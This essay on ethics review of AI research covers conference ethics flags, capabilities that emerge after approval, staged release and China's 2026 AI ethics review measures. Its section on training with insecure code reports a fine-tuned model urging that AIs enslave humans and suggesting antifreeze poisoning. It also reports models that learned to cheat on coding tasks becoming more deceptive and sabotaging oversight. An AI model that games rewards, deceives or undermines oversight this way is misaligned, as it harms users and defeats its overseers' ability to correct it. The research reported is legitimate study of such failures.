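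A low rejection rate isn't necessarily a failure, since authors can fix many problems by adding a warning or restricting access to data. The unreliability of flags is more worrying. In 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. That is more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance (23 × 22 ÷ 882), but it means that a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other. Acceptance decisions were less noisy, but Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that about half of the list of accepted papers would still change if the conference repeated its review.

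The percentages in Bengio and colleagues' account imply that, when two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and they disagreed in another 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers that used datasets withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the organisers later found these papers by searching for keywords.

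In 2022, 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no category of concern listed, and 103 of those had no apparent ethical issue. ICML now asks reviewers to explain a flag in detail. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, for language-processing conferences, also require a justification and warn that too many flags could hold up valuable research. Requiring an explanation is an easy improvement, but it doesn't help identify ethical problems in papers that nobody flags.

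### Following flagged papers after rejection

Reviewers can influence authors only while they have a say in whether the paper is accepted. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens when reviewers lose that say. They studied ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers.

Researchers collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The yearly number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors before resubmitting it, so the researchers searched a database of publications for similar papers and read the likely matches. They confirmed 446 resubmissions.

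For each paper, the researchers found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put it in one of five categories.

| Change after the flag | What it means | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observable change | Authors left the concern unaddressed | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | They changed claims, limitations or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | They changed both | 57 | 13% |
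| Primarily procedures | They changed consent, oversight, data access or release | 14 | 3% |
| Primarily methods | They changed data, models, evaluations or experimental design | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the methods and procedures that worried the reviewer. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing identifiers, adding safety evaluations or getting consent.

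To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length while reviewers could still raise their scores, but the concessions they made were sometimes missing from the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others did, so its authors had little reason to think it had been rejected on ethical grounds.

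The team also invited 25 researchers to interviews, but only three agreed. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted some of the criticism but saw peer review as "really about an editorial process". This researcher's team cut the part that reviewers disliked, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. That comparison seems reasonable for ethics flags, since two committees rarely flag the same paper.

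### How much the 83% proves

The study's main limit, which Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. These could be the cases where review had the greatest effect. The team traced only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, leaving 1,411 unaccounted for. Many of those authors may have given up for other reasons, or published something too different to match. But if the flag led authors to drop a tenth of the untraced papers, or 141, counting those as changes would raise the share from 17% to 37%.

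The figure also assumes that every flag called for a change in the research. If ICLR's flags were like those at NeurIPS in 2021, about a third involved no ethical issue and needed no response. Even when a concern was real, NeurIPS's ethics reviewers often asked only for a better discussion of it. Some of the 153 rhetorical changes may therefore have been what the reviewer wanted.

Other problems could make the 17% too high. Authors may have added a safety test because the project had moved on, or because a technical reviewer asked for it. The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often methods change anyway. It also leaves out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the strongest reason to keep their promises.

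The study shows convincingly that authors often take a flagged paper elsewhere without changing the research, but it doesn't show that ethics review fails 83% of the time.

### Slower effects

Defenders of these rules can reply that they work gradually, by changing what researchers regard as normal. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited NeurIPS's process as one reason for starting their own ethics reviews. If so, conference review helped to start stronger reviews that take place earlier in the research, which might matter more than its effect on individual papers.

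The evidence from the papers is mixed. NeurIPS (2023) found it encouraging that the share of submissions with flags fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. But in 2023 the main track began to require reviewers to name an area of concern. Without the 80 flags from 2022 that named none, the main track's rate for that year would have been 2.7%, so the 2023 rate of 3.2% may be an increase. The dataset track improved more clearly, with its rate falling from 25% to 11%.

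Markus and colleagues looked for discussion of ethics and social problems in more than 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. The amount of such discussion fluctuated without a clear trend. The share of it produced by teams of only computer scientists rose from 49% to 71%, even though their share of all papers stayed roughly constant. This is consistent with changing norms within computer science, but the study didn't test whether conference rules were responsible. A paper can also discuss a social problem without the research being any safer.

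Review may also deter people from submitting bad work, or from starting it, but this would barely show up in conference statistics. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. Reviewers tended to flag papers they disliked anyway, so the flags may not have caused the difference. Deterrence might only move the work elsewhere, since a team that expects a flag can post a preprint and skip the conference.

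NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, with approval from an ethics committee. It could use one to test whether asking authors about ethics flags from earlier conferences changes their papers. It would ask a random half of authors, then have people who don't know which half each paper came from compare the final versions.

### Possible repairs

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors should confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the paper without telling the other reviewers about its history. This would directly address the problem they found, with little burden on most authors.

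A mistaken flag could follow a paper from one conference to the next, so it would be fairer to carry over only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed. Enforcement would also be uneven, because anyone can check a disclosure against ICLR's public reviews, but NeurIPS and ICML keep rejected papers private unless the authors agree to release them. The conferences would therefore have to share records.

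A second proposal is a short ethics submission before the full paper, early enough for authors to change how they collect data. This addresses the basic weakness of conference review, which is that it happens after the research is done. Bernstein and colleagues tried to avoid that problem at Stanford by reviewing projects at the funding stage. But early submissions would require many more reviewers. NeurIPS received 13,321 papers in 2023 and had 396 ethics reviewers. If each plan needed one reader and each reader took five, it would have needed almost 2,700. Many teams also choose a conference only once they have results. It makes more sense for conferences to offer early advice to projects with obvious risks, and leave compulsory early review to funders and universities.

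Conferences could match papers to ethics reviewers better. In 2021, NeurIPS had 92 ethics reviewers with expertise in fairness for 34 papers flagged on that subject, but only 13 with legal expertise for 28 papers flagged on legal issues. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) points out that a separate committee can include specialists in fields such as privacy and philosophy, and that only its members need thorough training. Authors might take criticism more seriously from someone who knows the subject. Organisers could also search every submission for withdrawn datasets and other recurring problems, so that finding them depends less on one reviewer noticing.

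### Work that conferences never see

None of these fixes gives a conference control over a product, since a company can release a model without submitting a paper. Even if it submits one, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all allow authors to post the paper online before review.

The companion chatbot and the large training run, two of the five invented projects used earlier to compare triggers, might never reach a conference reviewer. The academics who trained a model on virology papers would probably submit their work, but only after the model existed. The organisers could still make acceptance conditional on controlled access, since NeurIPS's Code of Ethics says that models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards when released. This condition would help only if the academics had not already put the model online.

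Conferences have the most power over people who need publications, such as students and academics looking for jobs. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update without a conference paper, and a rejection from NeurIPS would not have stopped it.

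## Capabilities that appear after approval

An ethics committee judges a plan, but a developer can measure a model's abilities only during or after training, and learns how it affects people only after release. WHO's complaint that committees review projects too early is therefore especially relevant to frontier models. Even an honest plan can miss abilities that nobody predicted, unintended changes in behaviour caused by training, and uses that the developer never considered.

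### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then the scores jumped. On a test about the meanings of words in context, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when it was given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. A later model of the same general design, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, did better than guessing, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged what more training would do.

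The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

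More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the jumps in performance they examined disappeared. When they asked more questions, they found that small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic did it slightly better than chance.

Some jumps in capability still appear with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used such scoring on two exam-style tests and found no improvement over guessing until the model's prediction error fell below a certain level. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

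All-or-nothing scoring is often right for reviewing a dangerous project. A person following instructions to make a pathogen needs every step to work, so a model that gets most steps right may be of little use until it suddenly becomes very useful. Steady progress on individual steps would still help the reviewer, because it might make that sudden change predictable.

### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

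Developers can predict fairly well how a model's error at predicting text will fall as they add computing power, but particular abilities are harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On others, performance got worse with scale, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Small changes to the experiment, such as the number of answers a multiple-choice question offered, could coincide with a completely different pattern.

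Reviewers also can't predict a model's abilities from the planned amount of computing alone. After the main training run, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can bring out hidden abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computing can differ widely.

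A newer method makes some forecasts much better. Performance on hard tests is usually difficult to forecast because small models score zero, which leaves no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution, so that even small models got some answers right. They then fitted a curve relating accuracy to hint size and model scale, and used it to predict how a large model would do without a hint.

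In one test, researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The large model solved 25.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The forecast was within three percentage points of that score, while an ordinary forecast was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

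This is an advance, but it works only for abilities somebody has thought to test. It also needs correct worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. For hazardous biology, that could mean writing out the instructions the developer wants to keep from spreading.

Forecasts also depend on careful work that a committee can't easily see. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that trying 16 training settings at each model size was not enough to reliably estimate even the trend in prediction error, but trying 256 was. A reviewer should therefore ask how a forecast was made as well as what it predicts.

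Even an imperfect forecast is useful if the developer writes it into the protocol. Suppose the academics who want to train a model on virology papers expect it to answer 40% of a set of hazardous questions. They could agree to stop and consult the committee if it reaches 50%. A score that high would show that the team had misunderstood its own model, and the committee could recognize this without knowing the correct forecast in advance.

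### The cryptography disclosure

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had already launched, to find better attacks on two algorithms. These were HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

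The next discovery was more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

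The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency issued an announcement that referred to the discoveries and urged a move to the newer standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld both their methods and the exact dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks, and they now plan to move to the newer standards themselves in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

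A committee reading the training plans could not have known which algorithms would prove weak. But after July, it could easily have guessed that a stronger model might find something worse, and asked what the company would do if it did. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and in this case the testing gave defenders a head start.

The handling seems sensible, but the companies and the government settled it among themselves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Secrecy may not last long, because if two companies can find such weaknesses separately, others probably can too. A reviewer could ask a developer to decide before testing starts who will learn of a dangerous finding, who may see the details, and who will warn the people at risk.

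### Training on insecure code

In cryptography, models were better than expected at something their developers were testing. In 2025, a team at the nonprofit Truthful AI found a change in behaviour it had not been looking for (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues wanted to know whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code containing a security flaw, and never told the model that the code was unsafe.

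The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, and rated its security at 15 out of 100. It also gave itself only 40 out of 100 for alignment with human values, which made the team suspicious. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but in response to harmless questions it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and advised a woman who was tired of her husband to feed him antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger one, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did.

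A reviewer of the original plan could have foreseen that someone might misuse a model that writes unsafe code, and told the team to keep it private. The other results would have been much harder to foresee. Before publishing, the team asked researchers who didn't know the results to rate how surprising various possible outcomes would be. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the work, these researchers found the actual results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. An ethics committee could hardly have been expected to predict what surprised specialists, though some people later said online that the results had been obvious.

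The effect also depended on details of the data that few reviewers would notice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it didn't appear when the team used secure code, or when the request explained that the insecure code was for teaching. Two plans could therefore involve almost the same code and produce very different models.

A committee could catch problems it didn't predict by requiring the team to ask the model a broad set of everyday questions before and after training, and to report any large change in the answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) used 44 questions. Asking that many would take an afternoon at most, and if each answer had an independent 5.9% chance of being malicious, asking each question once would produce at least one malicious answer about 93% of the time.

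Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and also by rewarding a model for wrong answers. In the reward experiments, the misbehaviour grew as training went on. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model, which they associate with a "toxic persona", that could sometimes be detected before the misbehaviour appeared in the model's answers. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misbehaviour from the model trained on insecure code. If so little training can fix the problem, it makes more sense to monitor the training than to forbid it, and a committee that had rejected the original study would have prevented a useful discovery.

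It isn't clear how much this matters for commercial models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, which includes much other data. When Wang and colleagues used mistakes written by people, they saw broad misbehaviour only in special cases. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Small academic projects often use training data as narrow as the original experiment's, so the team training on virology papers should test its model's general behaviour as well as its biology capabilities.

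### Uses that people find later

A finished model can also become more capable without further training when someone finds a better way to use it. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that this helped only models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Anyone who tested a large model before the technique was known would have underestimated what the model could do.

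Other surprises come from people with needs the developer never considered. Koko used GPT-3 to draft replies to people in distress, a use unlikely to have appeared in a plan for training a general-purpose language model. Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that a model's creator has seen only a fraction of its possible uses. A committee can ask how the developer will learn about new uses and what would make it restrict the model, since asking for a longer list of expected uses can't close this gap.

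### What medicine does after approval

Medicine has a similar problem, since nobody knows exactly what a new drug will do to people until people take it. Researchers therefore test drugs in stages. The first trials usually involve a few dozen people and mainly test safety and dose. Later ones involve hundreds and then often thousands, and researchers move to the next stage only if the results so far justify it.

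Staged release is the closest equivalent in AI. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for Mythos. Restricting Mythos this way is more like selling a drug by prescription than running a trial, because the restriction may be permanent.

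Staged release can serve as continuing review if somebody examines the results of each stage and can refuse the next. But trusted testers are a poor sample for studying misuse, because the company chose them for being unlikely to misuse the model. A small release can also miss rare harms. If 10,000 people use a model and none is seriously harmed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. Among 100 million users, that would be 30,000 people. Once a company releases a model for download, it can't return to a more limited release.

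Large drug trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who examine the results during the trial. The board can find out which patients are getting the drug, even when the researchers don't know, and it recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. An AI developer can similarly test saved copies of a model at set points during training.

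AI evaluators, however, find only what their tests cover, while a medical monitoring board knows to count deaths and strokes. A half-trained model can also look weaker than it will be when finished, so evaluators should give each copy some of the later training before testing it. Evaluators usually work for the developer, so a real equivalent of the medical board would mean giving outsiders the results as they arrive, not a report when the company is ready to launch.

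Statisticians also write stopping rules in advance for ending a trial early if the results show harm, a clear benefit, or little hope of learning anything. Writing the rules first matters because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If researchers test a useless drug five times during a trial, each time at the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 14% chance of seeming to have an effect at least once.

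The thresholds in company safety frameworks that pause work on a model are the AI equivalent of a clinical trial's stopping rules. They are harder to write because a company has to decide for itself how much ability is dangerous, whereas a trial's rules normally compare patients who get the drug with patients who don't. The company can also rewrite the threshold later. Stopping is less effective for AI because patients can usually stop taking a drug, but a paused training run leaves a model that staff can use and thieves can steal. A stopping rule for AI should therefore also specify who keeps access to the existing copies.

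Drug companies must report adverse events, meaning harm that occurs during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. In American trials, the sponsor generally has 15 days to tell the regulator about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

AI incident reports are less systematic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report admitting that it could have reacted sooner. That was at least 26 days after the incident, though OpenAI may have told those affected much earlier.

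Deadlines alone would not make AI reporting as good as medicine's. In a drug trial, researchers know who took the drug, and doctors see those people regularly. A fraud victim may never learn that a model wrote the messages, and the perpetrator won't report it. Publishing an incident can also spread the danger, as the cryptographic weaknesses show. Developers need a confidential way to report such findings quickly, followed by a public account once publication is safe.

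### How much changes in a year

Suppose a committee had approved a frontier project on 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and planned to review it again after a year, the usual interval under the Common Rule.

On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly. By 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) already covered its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, along with Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and new Chinese models. A company that released a new version every three months would release about four before the committee met again.

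Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale, is another measure of the pace. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put three leading models at 166, 164 and 162, so a year of progress is about three and a half times the gap between the first and third.

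If a problem is equally likely to appear at any time, the average delay before the next review is half the interval between reviews. The table shows how far the best score would rise during that delay.

| Time between reviews | Average wait | Rise in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 7 points |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3.5 points |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | about 1.8 points |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | about 0.6 points |

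Progress is uneven, so a jump can come between meetings even when they are frequent. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous record by five points, which is more than four months of progress at the usual rate.

The index measures general ability, not danger. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in Lee's comparison but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A rising score is a reason to review a model again, but a committee can't predict from the score what the review will find.

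Any fixed review interval, including those in China's rules, will be too long for some projects and needlessly short for others. A committee would do better to approve work only until something important changes. A new version, wider access, new tools, a score well above the forecast or a serious incident should each trigger another review, with a fixed date as a backstop in case nobody reports a change.

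## China's mandatory ethics review of AI projects

In China, companies and universities need an ethics committee's approval before they start AI work that carries ethical risks, even if the work has no human participants. The requirement also applies to companies that can avoid review by funders and conferences because they pay for their own research and never publish it.

Ten government bodies adopted the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an analysis by a European standards office, dates their release to 2 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced them the next day, so some accounts give 3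 April. MIIT leads on AI ethics, and the other nine bodies include the science, education and health ministries, the central bank and the internet regulator. Although labelled a trial, the measures are mandatory and took effect on issue.

### The 2023 rules behind them

The measures are China's first dedicated regulations on AI ethics review (Zhu, 2026, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*), but most of the duties come from general measures on science ethics. The government drew those up in September 2023, published them on 8 October and brought them into force on 1 December. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the 2023 measures as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

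The 2023 measures cover research on people and laboratory animals, much as other countries' rules do. They also cover work that involves neither if it may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, so they can apply to an AI project that uses only public text. The 2026 measures add human dignity to these concerns and specify what an AI applicant must submit and what a committee should check. On matters the 2026 measures don't address, the 2023 measures still apply, so anyone copying the system needs to read both.

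It is less clear which companies must have their own committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation of the final text, interprets the duty as covering every organisation that develops AI. But the rules refer to a 2023 provision that requires a committee only for organisations whose research "involves sensitive S&T ethics areas". A small firm adding a chatbot to its website probably doesn't need a committee, though someone would still have to review a risky project.

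### One application from start to finish

Suppose a food delivery company plans an AI system that assigns orders to couriers and sets a deadline for each delivery. The project's leader submits three documents to the company's ethics committee. The first is a project plan, which describes the project's purpose, staff and funding, how the algorithm will work, where the data will come from, how the team will test the system, and its expected users. The second is a risk assessment, which covers the ethical risks of the expected use and explains how the company will monitor them, prevent harm and respond to emergencies. The third is a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

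The committee then decides whether to accept the application. If anything is missing, it must list all the gaps at once, which saves the applicant from repeated requests. It also chooses a procedure:

- The simplified procedure is for projects no riskier than daily life, small changes that don't make an approved plan riskier, and follow-up reviews of projects that haven't changed much. At least two members handle it. If they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse, the case moves to the general procedure.
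- The general procedure requires a meeting.
- The emergency procedure is for events such as epidemics, and normally takes no more than 72 hours. The 2023 measures forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse for lower standards.

The courier system could encourage dangerous riding, so its ethics review requires a meeting. At least five committee members must attend, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Outside advisers can speak but not vote. The 2026 measures set no voting rule, so the 2023 rule applies. Approval requires votes from at least two thirds of the members present, which means four votes if only five attend.

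The committee considers six criteria. The last column shows what it might ask about the courier system.

| Criterion | What the committee checks | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Are faster meals worth more road accidents? |
| Fairness | Training data, design, bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Do the deadlines assume that every courier rides like the fastest? |
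| Control and trustworthiness | Whether the system copes with unusual conditions and users can intervene | Who can extend the deadlines in a storm? |
| Transparency | Whether the company discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks | Can couriers find out how it ranks them? |
| Accountability | Records of how the system works, and staff qualifications | Can investigators reconstruct a deadline after a crash? |
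| Privacy | How the company collects, stores and uses data | Does the app track couriers after work? |

The committee normally has 30 days from acceptance to approve the project, reject it, or send it back for changes and a second review. (Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text requires a second review.) If the committee doesn't approve the project, it must suggest changes or explain the rejection.

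A company team that disagrees with the committee's decision has three working days to appeal, but only to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days. Couriers who object to an approval have no right of appeal, though they can report a breach of the rules.

Once work begins, the project's leader must promptly report any change in the risks. The committee also carries out follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or end the project.

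### What changed from the draft

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) is a translation of the August 2025 draft, which differs from the final text on several points, so anyone working in English should check which version they are reading.

| Point | August 2025 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | Required for organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" | Required in line with the 2023 measures |
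| Risks the applicant must assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Review criteria | Five, without a separate one for privacy | Six, including privacy |
| One service centre doing both review and re-examination | Not prohibited | Prohibited for the same project |
| Laws named for penalties | Science and Technology Progress Law | That law and three on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

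Most of these changes strengthen the measures, but dropping "misuse and abuse" seriously weakens them for frontier models. A model intended to help biologists may be dangerous mainly because of what other people could do with it. A committee can still ask about misuse, since the measures list only the main contents of an application, but a company can meet the written requirement by describing only the expected use.

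### Service centres

A start-up may struggle to fill a committee, which needs at least seven members under the 2023 measures. Local authorities and ministries can therefore set up service centres within existing institutions to review projects. An organisation can use a centre if it has no committee or its committee lacks the expertise, and a developer who belongs to no organisation must use one. The centres also offer training and advice. They need full-time specialist staff, and the government supervises them.

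Geopolitechs considers this mix of supervision and support the most distinctive part of the system, because a company can buy ethics review expertise from outside. This is a sensible response to the shortage of reviewers who understand AI. However, the final text doesn't stop a centre from helping a company write an application and then approving it. If applicants pay the centres and can choose between them, strict centres may also lose business.

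Organisations working together can accept one another's reviews, which avoids duplication but makes each project depend on the committee that reviewed it. Liu Junrong, a medical ethics scholar at Guangzhou Medical University, warned that committees in medicine vary widely in competence and that mutual recognition doesn't remove the need for review (张, 2026, in *AI与伦理*). Those committees have far more experience than most AI companies.

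### Projects that need a second review

Three kinds of AI development need expert re-examination, a second review organised by the authorities:

- human-machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

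All three were already on the 2023 list, alongside four kinds of biological and medical research. The courier system might fall into the third category, but the company's own committee decides whether a project is listed.

After the committee's preliminary approval, the company applies to the provincial authority. Central state-owned companies and institutions directly under the central government apply to the relevant ministry instead. According to the CSET translation of the 2023 measures, the authority assembles a panel of at least five senior specialists in the field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody from the original committee may take part. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, taking account of China's technological development. Two thirds of all panel members must support the result.

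The authority normally has 30 days to reply, so the two reviews together can take about 60 days, plus any extensions. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The committee can't safely ignore a refusal, because running a listed project that has not passed re-examination is a violation. The company must register an approved project on a national platform within 30 days and report on it every year. Follow-up reviews are generally no more than six months apart, and a major change in risk requires repeating both reviews.

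The list of projects that need expert review leaves out some of the frontier model research that worries people most. It covers systems that merge people with machines, shape opinion or make decisions on their own, so a team training a model on virology papers probably wouldn't need an expert panel. Its university's committee should still review the project because of the risk to life and health. The ministries can revise the list, and adding dangerous biological and cyber capabilities would close much of this gap.

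### When filing replaces re-examination

Many projects on the list may also avoid review by the panel. China already requires some online services to file their algorithms with the government. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) of the law firm Han Kun, explains that this applies to recommendation systems and to deep synthesis, which includes AI-generated text, images and voices, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This condition is almost the same as the second category on the re-examination list.

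Article 26 of the 2026 measures lets such a project skip re-examination if a registration, filing or licensing regime already checks its compliance with ethical requirements. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT's science and technology department (工业和信息化部科技司) defends this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The company's own committee must still review the project, and on a plain reading the six-month follow-ups still apply.

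It is reasonable to avoid two government checks on the same question, but the checks may come at different times. Re-examination is meant to happen before development, while filing concerns a service for users, and the model may already exist by then. The 2023 exemption gave only administrative approval as an example, and the new one adds registration and filing, which are usually lighter procedures.

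Geopolitechs states that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. That would make the exemption easier to defend, but the measures contain no such requirement. Under the current text, the courier system might go to an expert panel because it has little influence on public opinion, while a chatbot with a hundred million users could be exempt.

### How much depends on the company

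A project needs review only if it may pose ethical risks, which the 2023 measures define circularly as risks "identified from an ethical perspective". The project's leader makes the first assessment, using a method written by the committee. If the leader sees no risk, nobody else has to look at the plan. Applicants for EU grants overlooked many issues when they assessed their own projects, and Chinese project leaders probably will too.

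At a conference in November 2026, the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said that technology ethics is hard to put into practice because it has principles but lacks concrete measures (刘 (2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). Jiang was talking about technology ethics in general, but MIIT also admits in its explanation of the AI measures that companies lack technical methods, complete standards and tools for governing AI ethics.

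段, 王 and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the measures turn abstract principles into steps that regulators can enforce and check. Wei Yiming, an industry and technology specialist quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), calls them an important extension and refinement of the existing system. Both assessments are fair but limited, because a regulator can easily confirm that five people met and voted within 30 days, but it is much harder to tell whether they judged the project well.

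The committees have more formal power than most company review groups elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, but a Chinese company breaks the rules if it starts a project without the required approval or interferes with the review. Under the 2023 measures, members with a conflict of interest should also step aside, and committees must include people from outside the organisation, which Facebook's group of five did not.

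The measures tell companies to ensure the committee's independence but leave them to work out how. The company provides the committee's money, staff and offices, and members can serve repeated terms of up to five years. The rules don't say how many outsiders there must be, so a company could appoint a committee of six employees and one professor friendly to the company.

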